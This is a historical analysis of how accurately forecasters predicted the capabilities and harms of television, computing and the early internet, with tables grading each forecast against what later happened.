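Seven of thirteen is a respectable hit rate, although all thirteen already existed in some form, so the committee was mostly forecasting adoption. The list's coverage was poorer, since it omitted the electronic computer, the nuclear reactor and mass-produced antibiotics, which all arrived within ten years.

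The committee's best forecast of harm concerned the mechanical cotton picker. Without giving a date, it asked whether the machine would send the South's surplus workers to northern and western cities, and warned that the effect on Black Americans might be "catastrophic". Millions of Black southerners did move over the next three decades, and the picker eliminated most of the jobs they had done. The committee was right about how the picker could drive migration, but the machine was only one cause, because many people left before it was common, drawn by factory work during the war.

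The study for which Gilfillan wrote the chapter on how earlier predictions of inventions had fared also measured how long nineteen useful inventions had taken to spread. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, 14 more before commercial success, and 12 more before important use, or 50 years in all. Counting 50 years from Rosing's experiments of about 1911 puts television's important use at about 1961, much closer to what happened than Gilfillan's guess of 1932. But Paul Nipkow had patented a scanning disc for television in 1884, and counting from that patent gives 1934. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on the choice of starting point, which is easier to make afterwards.

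The study said that the basic engineering of television was done and that a station could already send fairly good pictures over a radius of 10 to 20 miles. The next problem was "Who is to pay for television?" The study also questioned whether viewers would be willing to sit in a darkened living room peering at a screen. It expected drama to become the most popular entertainment, at the expense of music, and television mainly to intensify the social effects that radio already had.

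It named three problems. The first was that competition from home viewing might force "important economic readjustments" on cinemas, which it did. The second was that censorship would be stricter than in radio because there would be fewer channels. This was mostly wrong about government censorship, since Congress had barred the FCC from censoring programmes in 1934. Networks, sponsors and an industry code did restrict what viewers saw, however. The third was that television would increase "the already astounding possibilities of propaganda". This forecast did not specify who would spread the propaganda or how much stronger it would be, so almost any later use of television by a politician would fulfil it.

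### Newspapers printed at home by radio

Facsimile, another of the thirteen inventions, shows that a capability can arrive without being used as forecasters expected. A facsimile receiver printed text and pictures sent by radio, so a family could wake to a newspaper delivered overnight. In the mid-1930s the trade magazine Radio Today wrote of facsimile's "boundless possibilities", including a continuous "magazine of the air" with comic strips and educational material. By 1937 several stations were sending printed pages between midnight and morning, and by the end of that year RCA had a system on the market, according to Broadcasting (1950). The federal study predicted that big-city and chain newspapers would deliver their pages by facsimile.

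Few households ever bought a machine to print newspapers at home. In *How Technology Changes Society*, Ogburn (1947) was still unsure how much use the machine would have, and gave reasons it might have little. A central press could print a newspaper and a messenger could deliver it for less. Farmers had the most to gain because they waited longest for their papers, but many had no electricity, and others might prefer to spend the money on something else. They could also hear the news on the radio.

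None of Ogburn's reasons concerned whether the machine worked. Anyone who had predicted that facsimile would ruin local newspapers would have been right about the capability but wrong about the harm, because the use that would have caused the harm never became common.

### How quickly Americans bought sets

Television spread slowly at first and then very fast. According to Elon University, about 8,000 American households had a set in 1946, and 45.7 million, nearly nine in ten, had one by 1960. Charles Siepmann, a former BBC official who taught in New York, put the number of sets in early 1950 at more than 4 million in *Radio Television and Society* (1950). He thought television so unpredictable that he warned readers to expect prophecies "doomed" to derision.

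Siepmann was also surprised that wealthy families did not buy most of the sets, given that a set cost $384 on average in one surveyed town near New York. Lower- and middle-income families made up 83% of that town's population and owned 82% of its sets. Among owners surveyed for CBS, only 11% belonged to the top income group.

FCC officials made forecasts specific enough to check. In May 1949 its chairman, Wayne Coy, expected 600 to 800 stations within five years, but there were about 400 in 1954. He also expected a coast-to-coast link in about two years, and it opened in September 1951. In June 1949 Commissioner George Sterling predicted 20 million sets within five years, and the number of sets passed 20 million well before then.

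Coy's station forecast failed partly because stations interfered with one another more than the FCC's engineers had expected. When the FCC discovered this in September 1948, it stopped processing new licences. Officials hoped the "freeze" would last six months, but it lasted until 1952. Writers had warned about interference between wireless stations half a century earlier, but the FCC couldn't work out from the mechanism alone how far apart to put transmitters.

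### What critics feared by 1950

*Television* (1938), an early attack by Frank Waldrop and Joseph Borkin, was about who would control the industry. In its foreword, a member of the FCC wrote that monopoly was important but that the "demoralization of the home" mattered more. The foreword also repeated a Harvard professor's question about what would happen to a nation when thirty million homes simultaneously received a message designed to arouse hatred of some person, race or nation. American television had carried no such campaign on that scale by 1960. Licensing and advertisers' fear of giving offence may explain this, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the warning was a false alarm.

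Siepmann forecast more specifically that commercial control would narrow the range of programmes. Television cost four or five times as much as radio, and an hour of drama cost about $20,000. Because sponsors paid these bills, he expected them to want the largest possible audience at every hour, and broadcasters to drop programmes that appealed only to a minority. He thought viewers in 1950 might be seeing the widest range of programmes they would get for years, because stations still had hours that no sponsor wanted. He cited a speech by Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, who said a mass medium must concern itself with "the common denominator of mass interest".

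This forecast held up fairly well. By the late 1950s, quiz shows, westerns and comedies filled the evening schedules, and most of the live drama series that critics admired had gone. Skornia (1965) argued in *Television and Society* that the dominance of commercial broadcasting had served sales and advertising better than the public. That is a critic's judgement, and the size of the audiences suggests that many viewers liked what they got. Siepmann and Gilfillan had both expected a few large producers to seek a family audience, but Gilfillan concluded that programmes would be wholesome, and Siepmann that they would be bland.

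Siepmann's worries about children and passivity were less definite, and he did not predict any particular damage. Surveys found that children in homes with television often watched for more than two hours in the evening. Before television, they had probably listened to the radio for little more than half an hour. In another survey, 66% of respondents said television brought the family closer together. Siepmann doubted that a family "grouped in silence" around a set was really closer, and asked whether people would rely less on their inner resources.

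Siepmann's reassuring forecasts were less accurate. He thought television would have limited power to draw women away from daytime radio because it had to be watched as well as heard, but the daytime serials moved to television and their audiences followed. Film executives told him that losing 20 to 25% of their revenue would ruin them, and he saw no sign that cinema-going would fall by nearly that much. It fell by more than a quarter during the 1950s, although Hollywood survived, partly by making programmes for television, as he had suggested it could.

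### What later research found

The FCC's freeze on new stations accidentally made television's effects easier to measure. Some cities had stations before the freeze began in September 1948, while others had to wait until after 1952. Researchers could therefore compare people of the same age in the same years who differed mainly in whether television had reached their city.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used this method to study children in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). They estimated that each extra year of television before school raised scores in adolescence by about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil up by less than one percentile. They ruled out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. These results are evidence against the fear that early television made children worse at school, but the tests did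 not measure behaviour.

The evidence on aggression is less reassuring. *Effects of Television on Children* (Comstock, 1975) reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation, and in 1994 Haejung Paik and George Comstock pooled 217 studies of television violence. They found an average correlation of 0.31 between watching violence and antisocial behaviour, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was only 0.19 in surveys, which reflect ordinary viewing better than laboratory experiments do, and some of it may arise because aggressive children choose violent programmes.

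In *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (1982), Karen Hennigan and colleagues compared cities that got television before the licensing freeze with cities that got it after. They found no consistent rise in violent crime when television arrived, but larceny, which is theft without force, did increase. They suspected that seeing other people's possessions on the screen made poorer viewers feel deprived, whereas the usual warning had been that viewers would copy the crimes they watched.

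None of these forecasters named lower voter turnout as a harm of television. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Gentzkow found that the arrival of television reduced voting and accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the 1950s. People who bought sets read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which carried more political news than television did, and they came to know less about politics. Gilfillan had expected television to revive oratory, and the 1937 study had pointed out that voters would see candidates as well as hear them. Siepmann cited a survey in which reading fell by about a fifth in homes with television, but he did not connect this to voting.

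### The television forecasts compared

The table grades forecasts of adoption together with forecasts of capabilities, as the table for radio did. The quotations from de Forest and Baird are provisional because their original publication is uncertain.

| Year and author | Capability or harm | How specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912, Gilfillan | Capability: live pictures and sound sent by wire to the home | 2 | True, but by radio waves at first |
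| 1912, Gilfillan | Capability: recorded programmes on request | 2 | True only decades later |
| 1912, Gilfillan | Capability: in most homes within twenty years | 4 | About 22 years late |
| 1912, Gilfillan | Harm: nearly all theatres, cinemas and orchestras will close | 3 | False as stated; cinemas lost much of their audience |
| 1912, Gilfillan | Neither (a social benefit): an "excellent" moral tone | 2 | Too vague to grade; no legal censorship board |
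| 1926, de Forest | Capability: television is commercially impossible | 1 | False |
| 1931, Baird | Capability: cathode ray tubes will not work for television | 2 | False |
| 1937, federal study | Capability: television is near | 1 | True; commercial broadcasts began in 1941 |
| 1937, federal study | Capability: newspapers delivered by radio facsimile | 2 | The machines worked, but few households bought them |
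| 1937, federal study | Harm: home viewing will disrupt the cinema business | 2 | True |
| 1937, federal study | Harm: scarce channels will bring stricter censorship | 2 | Mostly false for government; the industry restricted itself |
| 1937, federal study | Harm: stronger propaganda | 1 | Too vague to grade |
| 1938, foreword to Waldrop and Borkin | Harm: one message of hatred reaching thirty million homes | 2 | Did not occur in America by 1960; reason unclear |
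| 1949, Coy | Capability: 600 to 800 stations in five years | 4 | False; about 400 |
| 1949, Coy | Capability: a coast-to-coast link in two years | 4 | True, about four months late |
| 1949, Sterling | Capability: 20 million sets in five years | 4 | True, and too low |
| 1950, Siepmann | Harm: sponsors' costs will squeeze out minority programmes | 2 | Broadly true |
| 1950, Siepmann | Harm: families and individuals will become more passive | 1 | Too vague to grade |

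## Computing: what was forecast and what happened, 1945–1975

### Moore's straight line

In July 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, predicted that calculating machines would be electrical, take instructions, adapt to many kinds of work and calculate extremely fast. Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, judged that in terms of function Bush had scored "a virtual bull's-eye". But Bush had not assumed that a computer would store its own program, and he had not counted on transistors.

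Twenty years later Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a much more specific forecast. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until the chip is so complex that defects ruin too many copies and the cost rises again. So at any time there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years, and expected the number to reach 65,000 by 1975.

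His line began with a single transistor in 1959, which gives a simple formula:

Components per chip = 2^(year − 1959)

Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which gives 64 for 1965 and 65,536 for 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn his trend line through only five points.

Moore (1995) later checked his forecast in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* and found that the most complex chip on sale in 1975 had about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted. With the number doubling every year, that was an error of one year, after a decade in which the number had grown about 500 times. No capability forecast about radio or television was as accurate at that level of detail.

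### Why the trend could be extended

The 1975 chip was a type of memory that nobody had invented in 1965, so Moore cannot have foreseen how the industry would reach the number he had predicted. *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) traces the growth since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area, which together account for a 640-fold increase. The trend line had risen about 65,000-fold, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design.

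The forecast could still hold if any one of these fell short, because progress in the others could make up for it. Moore also knew that the industry was far from any physical limit. Smaller components were cheaper, faster and more reliable, and buyers kept finding uses for them, so sales paid for the next round of improvements. Radio and television had no comparable measure that engineers could plot for years and expect to keep rising.

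A forecast can also come true because people adopt it as a target. Mollick (2006) argues that chip makers came to base their production goals on Moore's law, and that the law seems accurate in large part because it was periodically revised. This objection applies less to the first decade, before the industry had adopted the forecast as a rule.

Moore made the first revision in 1975. He thought clever design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected doubling to slow to once every two years by about 1980. Growth slowed to that rate immediately. Moore had expected larger memory chips under development at Intel, which he had co-founded, to keep up the old pace for a few more years, but radiation from the packaging material corrupted their data and they never went on sale. He later said that his calculation had implied an immediate slowdown and that "too much information"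 had led him to predict a later one.

### The computer utility

Moore also expected cheap chips to lead to automatic controls for cars, portable communications equipment, electronic wristwatches and "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer". All of these arrived. Digital watches went on sale in 1972, home computers spread from the late 1970s, and commercial handheld telephones followed in 1983. But Moore gave no dates, and he did not choose between a home computer and a terminal.

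Most writers of the time expected people to use terminals. Greenberger, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imagined an "information utility" that would sell computing much as a power company sells electricity. Homes, shops and offices would connect to it, and one or two giant firms would probably dominate the business. *Time* magazine expected "a sort of public utility of information". Fano (1967), in *The Computer Utility and the Community*, thought engineers could build networks to serve the general public within a decade.

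They were extrapolating from a working system. Fano described a computer at MIT that used time-sharing, switching rapidly among up to 30 people at once and usually answering small requests within a few seconds. Time-sharing made economic sense while large computers did more work per dollar than small ones. According to a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law, paying twice as much for a computer bought four times the computing power, so thirty people could get far more computing power by sharing one large machine than by spending the same money on thirty small ones.

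Cheap chips removed that advantage. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services business until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. Businesses did buy remote computing, as Greenberger expected, but most households waited until they could own a computer. Greenberger had pointed out that the cost of computing was falling steadily while electricity prices had not changed for over twenty years, but he didn't conclude that people might eventually stop sharing computers.

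Quartz traces cloud computing, in which companies rent out the use of large data centres, back to time-sharing. That makes the utility forecast partly right after about four decades, although people now reach these centres from their own computers. The forecasters knew what the hardware could do and roughly what people would want from it, but they were wrong about who would own it, which depended on the relative prices of large and small machines.

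### Forecasts for the year 2000

*Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, contains forecasts of both capabilities and harms, so the two can be compared within one document. The issue published the early work of a commission led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. It also included Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list of a hundred likely innovations and Fred Iklé's essay on whether anyone can evaluate social predictions, both of which matter to later studies of forecasting.

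Bell wrote that no reliable methods of forecasting existed, "even in technology", but that "predicting the social future is relatively easy" because the main problems of 2000 were already visible in 1967. He listed the environment, city planning, the growth of postgraduate education, crowding, the loss of privacy and the weakness of political institutions under pressure from many interest groups. He cited as precedent *Recent Social Trends*, the 1933 study that contained Ogburn and Gilfillan's list of radio's effects.

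These problems did persist, but Bell mostly named broad types of outcome without saying how bad they would become. His one "certain" prediction was that public authorities would face more problems than ever, which would be hard to prove wrong. Social forecasting looked much harder when contributors made more specific predictions. The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected America's international power to be disintegrating by 2000, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no equal. Bell had warned that international relations were the hardest subject to predict.

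Bell's technological forecasts were more specific and less successful. He expected a national computer utility with "tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices". By 2000 about half of American households had a computer, but no central utility ran them. He was right that people would use such machines to order goods and look up information. He also expected supersonic aircraft to bring the world closer together, but Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971 and few people flew on the European Concorde.

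John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, described cheaper transmission and cheaper electronics in detail but admitted that he did not "fully know how they will be used". He thought inventions create needs as often as they meet them. His example was the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented when the communications industry probably wanted better telegraphs.

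Pierce's forecasts of capability were good on the kind of device and weaker on the route and the date:

- **Satellites:** He said a domestic satellite system could be running within a few years, and the first American one began service in 1974.
- **Mobile phones:** He expected better car telephones and even pocket telephones if regulators set aside enough radio frequencies. Regulators did so, and commercial cellular service began in America in 1983.
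- **Light:** He thought lasers could carry enormous numbers of calls through buried pipes, with heated and cooled gas acting as lenses. Light did take over long-distance traffic, but it travelled through glass fibres.
- **Office records:** He believed that within a few years typists would put virtually all business records into a form computers could read. This took more than a decade.

Pierce was less successful at predicting social effects. He thought television made it difficult for differences in dialect, interests or attitudes to persist, but linguists later found that the accents of several large American cities were growing further apart. He also praised cable television for offering more channels, which eventually helped viewers with different interests watch different things.

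The law professor Harry Kalven wrote about harm, predicting that by 2000 it would be possible to watch a person constantly without the person knowing. Governments would use the technology, and so would employers, insurers and suspicious spouses. Lenders would persuade people to disclose their finances, and computers might combine tax, welfare and police files into a detailed profile of everyone. Society would then lose "its benign capacity to forget". He also feared that invading people's privacy would become entertainment.

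Most of this was right. Hidden cameras and microphones became cheap, employers read their workers' email, and *Big Brother*, a television programme that filmed people in a house day and night, began in 1999. The profiles also appeared, though companies compiled many of them and no single government file covered everyone. Kalven was wrong in suggesting that birth control might become a patriotic duty and that people might question the secrecy of the voting booth and the confessional. He presented the essay as a slide from "forecast to fantasy", so it is hard to tell how firmly he held any of these views. Even so, he was more specific about the loss of privacy than Bell was, and he named several of the mechanisms correctly.

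### Machines and mass unemployment

The most widely discussed harm of early computing was unemployment. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machines would put so many people out of work that the Depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke". He thought the machines would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, unless a war sped them up. Few harm forecasts of any period include a mechanism, a severity and a date, as his did. His forecast was wrong, since US unemployment was 3.5% in 1969, compared with about 25% in 1933.

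The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, revived the warning in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The unemployment rate had been at least 5.5% through the early 1960s, and the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure. It blamed the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", because the machines' abilities were rising faster than many people could keep up with. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

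Several of the claims in the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution's memorandum can be checked:

- **Private employment:** The committee suggested that private employers would create no significant number of jobs in coming years. They added about 15 million in the next ten.
- **Productivity:** It expected output per hour of work to grow faster and faster. Growth fell back in the late 1960s and slowed sharply after 1973.
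- **Black unemployment:** It said the rate could not be expected to fall substantially. The official rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, although that was still about twice the white rate.
- **People leaving the workforce:** It warned that discouraged workers were giving up the search for jobs. The share of all adults in the workforce rose over the next decade as more women took jobs, but the share of men fell by about three percentage points.

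Johnson's 1964 tax cut, which was meant to create jobs, and spending on the Vietnam War helped reduce unemployment. Government action may therefore have prevented the harm the committee warned of, but the committee had argued that the industrial system was "no longer viable" and that measures to raise spending could not solve the problem. The success of the tax cut and war spending is evidence that weak demand, rather than automation, had caused most of the unemployment.

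Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* called the thesis a fantasy, though one plausible enough to influence many people. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower considered a national commission on automation at its *Nation's Manpower Revolution* hearings in July 1964, and Congress soon created one, with Bell among its members. The commission reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general.

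The unemployment warning was therefore a false alarm for the period it covered. It was right that computers would take over particular tasks, but it greatly underestimated how long this would take and how many other jobs would appear. A version without a date could still come true, but it would not have helped a government in 1964 decide whether to replace wages with a guaranteed income.

### A file on everyone

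In 1964 Greenberger described how computers would record everyday purchases and the information utility could then sell the records. He considered this a benefit because researchers would no longer need expensive surveys, and the utility would earn money both from handling a sale and from selling data about it. He foresaw how the trade in personal data would work, but not why people might object to it.

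The objections became a political dispute over a proposed National Data Center. In 1965 a committee of social scientists asked the federal government to combine statistical records from many agencies in one place. A House subcommittee held hearings in July 1966, where members and witnesses warned that such a centre could become a store of personal dossiers. Paul Baran, an engineer at the research institute RAND, pointed out that connecting many separate computers could endanger privacy in the same way. Congress never funded the centre.

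The psychologist George Miller warned in Daedalus that once storage became so cheap that nobody needed to discard information, governments would be tempted to keep complete files on their citizens. But Miller also wanted large central databases for social science, and hoped that privacy laws would not be strict enough to prevent them.

In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the lawyer and political scientist Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. By this definition, someone could lose privacy even if every fact in a file was correct and nobody had stolen it. Westin and Michael Baker visited 55 organisations to check whether computers were greatly expanding the information collected about each person. They reported in 1972 that this had not yet happened and that computers had mostly sped up existing record-keeping. The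 warnings about privacy were early but had some basis. In 1970 a former Army intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, had revealed that the Army was keeping files on civilian protesters, some of them on computers.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) proposed a code of fair information practices with five rules:

- No organisation may keep a secret system of personal records.
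- People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use and take precautions against misuse.

None of these rules depends on what computers would be able to do or when. They apply to a paper file as well as a national network, so lawmakers could adopt them while forecasters still disagreed about the computer utility.

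The Privacy Act of 1974 applied much of the code to federal agencies but left most private companies alone. *Computer Privacy and Computer Security* (Ware, 1974) had recommended this division, with separate laws for private business as problems came to light. Ware also wanted limits on the use of Social Security numbers to identify people, and the Act included some. Sweden had gone further in 1973 by requiring organisations to get a licence before keeping computerised personal records.

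The American law had a large gap, because an agency could share records without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it had collected them. In 1977 HEW itself relied on this exception to compare welfare rolls with the federal payroll to find people claiming benefits improperly.

Critics correctly predicted the loss of privacy and its main mechanism, although many expected the danger to come from one central computer rather than many connected ones. Congress prevented the National Data Center from being built, so its absence does not make their warning a false alarm. The broader loss of privacy happened anyway, largely in businesses that the 1974 Privacy Act did not cover.

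### Shared computers that leaked

Willis Ware, who also chaired the HEW committee, was a computer engineer at RAND. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, warned that when several people share a machine, information belonging to one can reach another. He went through the system part by part:

- **The central machine:** A fault in the hardware or software could switch off the protections that keep users' files apart.
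- **The staff:** An operator could replace the program that supervises the machine with a rigged one, and a repair engineer could learn how to get round its safeguards.
- **The lines:** An eavesdropper could tap the connection or pick up stray radio signals from the equipment.
- **The users:** Someone could steal a password, or make small changes to the software that would secretly allow access later.

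Ware expected outsiders to attack commercial systems as well as military ones, because private information would always be valuable to someone. He noted that no clear body of law protected such information, and that a company could not easily check whether a manufacturer had left a secret entrance in the software it supplied. He also asked whether a foreign government might one day attack a commercial network, though he did not predict it. In the 1980s, West German hackers sold material from American computers to the Soviet secret service.

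Researchers had outlined solutions. At the same conference, Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, proposed passwords that work only once, shielding against stray signals, and regular checks on hardware, software and staff. They thought designers could make the cost of protection proportional to the amount a customer wanted. The designers of Multics, MIT's next time-sharing system, planned activity logs that one or two people could not easily erase unnoticed. But *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) conceded that protecting systems that their builders did not yet fully understand was "a large and intricate problem".

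Security failures came quickly. In the mid-1960s, a mix-up between two files on MIT's earlier system had already displayed the full list of passwords to everyone who logged in. In 1971, Hugh Ward, a programmer at a California computer company, used a telephone line to copy a program from a competitor's machine. In 1974, two Air Force researchers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reported that they had broken into Multics, one of the most carefully protected systems of its time, and shown how to install a hidden entrance.

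Ware also predicted that, without strong laws, owners would pay for protection only against the threats they could see, and might accept much simpler safeguards than they would need against a sophisticated attack. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) therefore argued for designing safeguards before data banks spread widely. The companies that ran them might neither know nor care what their clients did with the data, and had no trade body to police them.

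That same year a Defense Department committee under Ware completed a much longer report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*. It concluded that existing technology could not secure a computer open to users without security clearance. The government kept the report classified for nine years, and RAND republished it in 1979. In a note on the report's history, Ware (2000) credits it with starting computer security work in the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. Of the three harm warnings, this one was right and largely neglected. The military did not ignore it, but most commercial buyers never saw the report while the industry was growing fastest.

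### The computing forecasts compared

The warnings about privacy and security relied on facts already true in 1967: storage was getting cheaper, and people who shared a machine could reach one another's data. Engineers had foreseen radio interference in the same way, from what they knew about how signals spread. The unemployment warning was harder to make because it required estimating how fast machines would replace workers compared with how fast the economy would create new jobs.

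The table uses the same scale as before. It omits forecasts that computers would think like people, which are left for the history of artificial intelligence. This omission makes the record of capability forecasts look better than it otherwise would.

| Year and author | Capability or harm | How specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, Bush | Capability: fast, electrical, adaptable computing machines | 2 | True |
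| 1950, Wiener | Harm: automation will cause worse unemployment than the 1930s, within about 10 to 20 years | 4 | False alarm for that period |
| 1964, Greenberger | Capability: a computer utility for homes and businesses | 2 | True for many businesses; households bought their own computers |
| 1964, Triple Revolution committee | Harm: automation will end significant job growth in private business | 3 | False alarm; about 15 million new jobs in ten years |
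| 1965, Moore | Capability: 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 | 4 | Nearly right; 32,000, or about one year behind |
| 1965, Moore | Capability: home computers or terminals, car controls, portable communications, electronic watches | 1 | True |
| 1967, Bell | Capability: a national computer utility with tens of thousands of terminals by 2000 | 4 | Wrong about the design and far too low |
| 1967, Bell | Harm: less privacy | 1 | True, but already under way |
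| 1967, Pierce | Capability: pocket telephones, if regulators provide frequencies | 2 | True from 1983 |
| 1967, Pierce | Capability: laser light will carry calls through pipes with gas lenses | 2 | Right about light, wrong about the pipes |
| 1967, Pierce | Capability: nearly all business records readable by computer within a few years | 4 | True, but more than a decade late |
| 1967, Kalven | Harm: constant, undetected surveillance will be possible by 2000 | 4 | Broadly true |
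| 1967, Kalven | Harm: combined files will produce a detailed profile of everyone | 3 | Partly true; many separate profiles, but no single government file |
| 1967, Ware | Harm: outsiders will break into shared commercial computers | 2 | True by 1971; largely neglected |
| 1975, Moore | Capability: doubling will slow to every two years by about 1980 | 4 | Right about the rate; the change came at once |

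## The internet: what was forecast and what happened, 1973–2020

### Warnings from the network's builders

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department started in 1969 to connect computers at universities and research centres. Its engineers shared ideas in numbered memos called Requests for Comments. Two early memos described problems that later affected nearly everyone online.

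The first was by Bob Metcalfe, the engineer who later wrongly forecast the internet's collapse. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) gave three reasons why computers on the ARPANET were vulnerable to break-ins by outsiders. First, sites were used to controlling physical access to their machines, and many users chose easily guessed passwords, such as their initials. Second, anyone could dial into the network through a device called a TIP, which did not require callers to identify themselves, and people passed its telephone numbers around. Third, some people enjoyed breaking into systems.

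Metcalfe was mostly reporting what had already happened. In the previous few weeks, intruders had crashed at least two major computers, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the main password of a third. He added only that he suspected the number of break-ins was growing. He was right, and the weaknesses lasted for years. A system for checking the identity of dial-in callers did not arrive until 1984, and in 1988 the Morris worm spread to several thousand computers, partly by trying users' own names as passwords.

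Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, pointed out that a computer on the ARPANET had to read every message addressed to it, even unwanted ones. A faulty machine could therefore send so many messages that the recipient had little time left for its own users. Postel proposed letting a computer tell the network to refuse messages from a particular sender. The switching machine nearest the recipient could discard them, but only after they had crossed the network, so he also suggested that the switching machine nearest the sender could block them.

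Postel correctly predicted how the harm would work but not who would cause it. In 1978 a computer salesman sent an advertisement to nearly 400 ARPANET users, and *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999) later called spam "a monumental problem". Lindberg, in *Anti-Spam Recommendations*, calculated that a single 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one internet provider took up 100 megabytes, so 40 such mailings would fill one of the best disks of the time. The burden fell on the recipients, as Postel had expected. But he was thinking of machines that malfunctioned or were "simply annoying", and the network knew those machines' addresses. Spammers often used false return addresses, which helped them evade lists of refused senders.

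Engineers often left known weaknesses alone until somebody exploited them. *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* reviews flaws that Bellovin had described in 1989 in the internet's basic rules for exchanging data. Some computers trusted any message that seemed to come from a familiar address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine by guessing a number used to open a connection. According to Bellovin, this attack received little attention outside his paper until the hacker Kevin Mitnick used it in 1994. Bellovin later designed a fix, but fewer sites adopted it than he had hoped, and the extra computing it required mattered to very large web servers.

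Bellovin thinks such flaws are very hard to fix once many machines depend on the existing rules, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. But engineers knew about the flaws while the network was still small, so the other half, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, does not hold here.

### The videotex report of 1982

Metcalfe and Postel described a network that already existed. In June 1982 the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California, published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, which forecast how online services would change American life by 1998. The National Science Foundation commissioned the study, which cost $226,000 according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982).

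The Institute's researchers expected most people to go online through teletext and videotex, two technologies that few Americans now remember. Teletext sent pages of text one way, usually inside a television signal. Videotex worked in both directions, so a household could use a television or a special terminal to call up information, send messages or shop over a telephone line or cable. The researchers estimated that 40% of American households would have videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the email newsletter HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982).

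Neither technology caught on in the United States. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million. Pew Research Center attributes the failure to slow speeds and a lack of common standards. But in August 2000 about 42% of American households had internet access, and they used it for most of the things that the Institute had listed. The Institute had forecast almost exactly how many homes would have such a service, but expected a different technology to provide it.

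The researchers also named several harms. The table sets out what each one required, to test whether it depended on videotex.

| Harm forecast in 1982 | What it required | What happened by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a household's preferences and behaviour will flow out of the home | A two-way service that can record what people do | True; websites and advertisers collect it routinely |
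| Someone will manipulate users for political or economic gain | A service too complex for users to understand fully | Attempts became common; how well they work is disputed |
| Some people will lack access | A service that costs money | True, though the gap narrowed |
| Consumers will need more protection | Buying from a distance | True, but it names only a class of problem |
| News will no longer need to be varied or objective | Readers who choose their own topics | Partly true |
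| Ties with traditional peer groups may break down | Easy contact with people who share an interest | Unclear |
| Working at home will raise difficult questions about working hours | Access to work from home | True, but mostly after smartphones spread |

None of the seven forecasts depended on videotex. The privacy forecast, for example, required only a two-way connection and a company that wanted to know about its customers, and the web had both. The Institute had also defined videotex broadly enough to include CompuServe and The Source, which people reached from home computers, as well as television-based systems, so its forecasts were not limited to one kind of terminal.

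### What other writers expected

Several people who disagreed with the Institute about the technology worried about the same harms. Lauren Weinstein, a computer specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied to the Times story two days after it appeared on the mailing list. Weinstein noted that most trials of these systems had been free, and expected demand to fall when companies began charging. Advertisers needed better displays than the systems offered, and families would not want to tie up their only telephone line. In Britain, where videotex was already on sale, most customers were businesses.

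This was a better forecast of videotex than the Institute's. France offers some support for it, because the telephone authority there gave terminals away and its Minitel system reached millions of homes. Weinstein also warned that paid services would divide people who could afford access from people who couldn't, and that the divide would become serious as the services became necessary for success. Although the Institute expected rapid adoption and Weinstein doubted it, both named unequal access as a problem.

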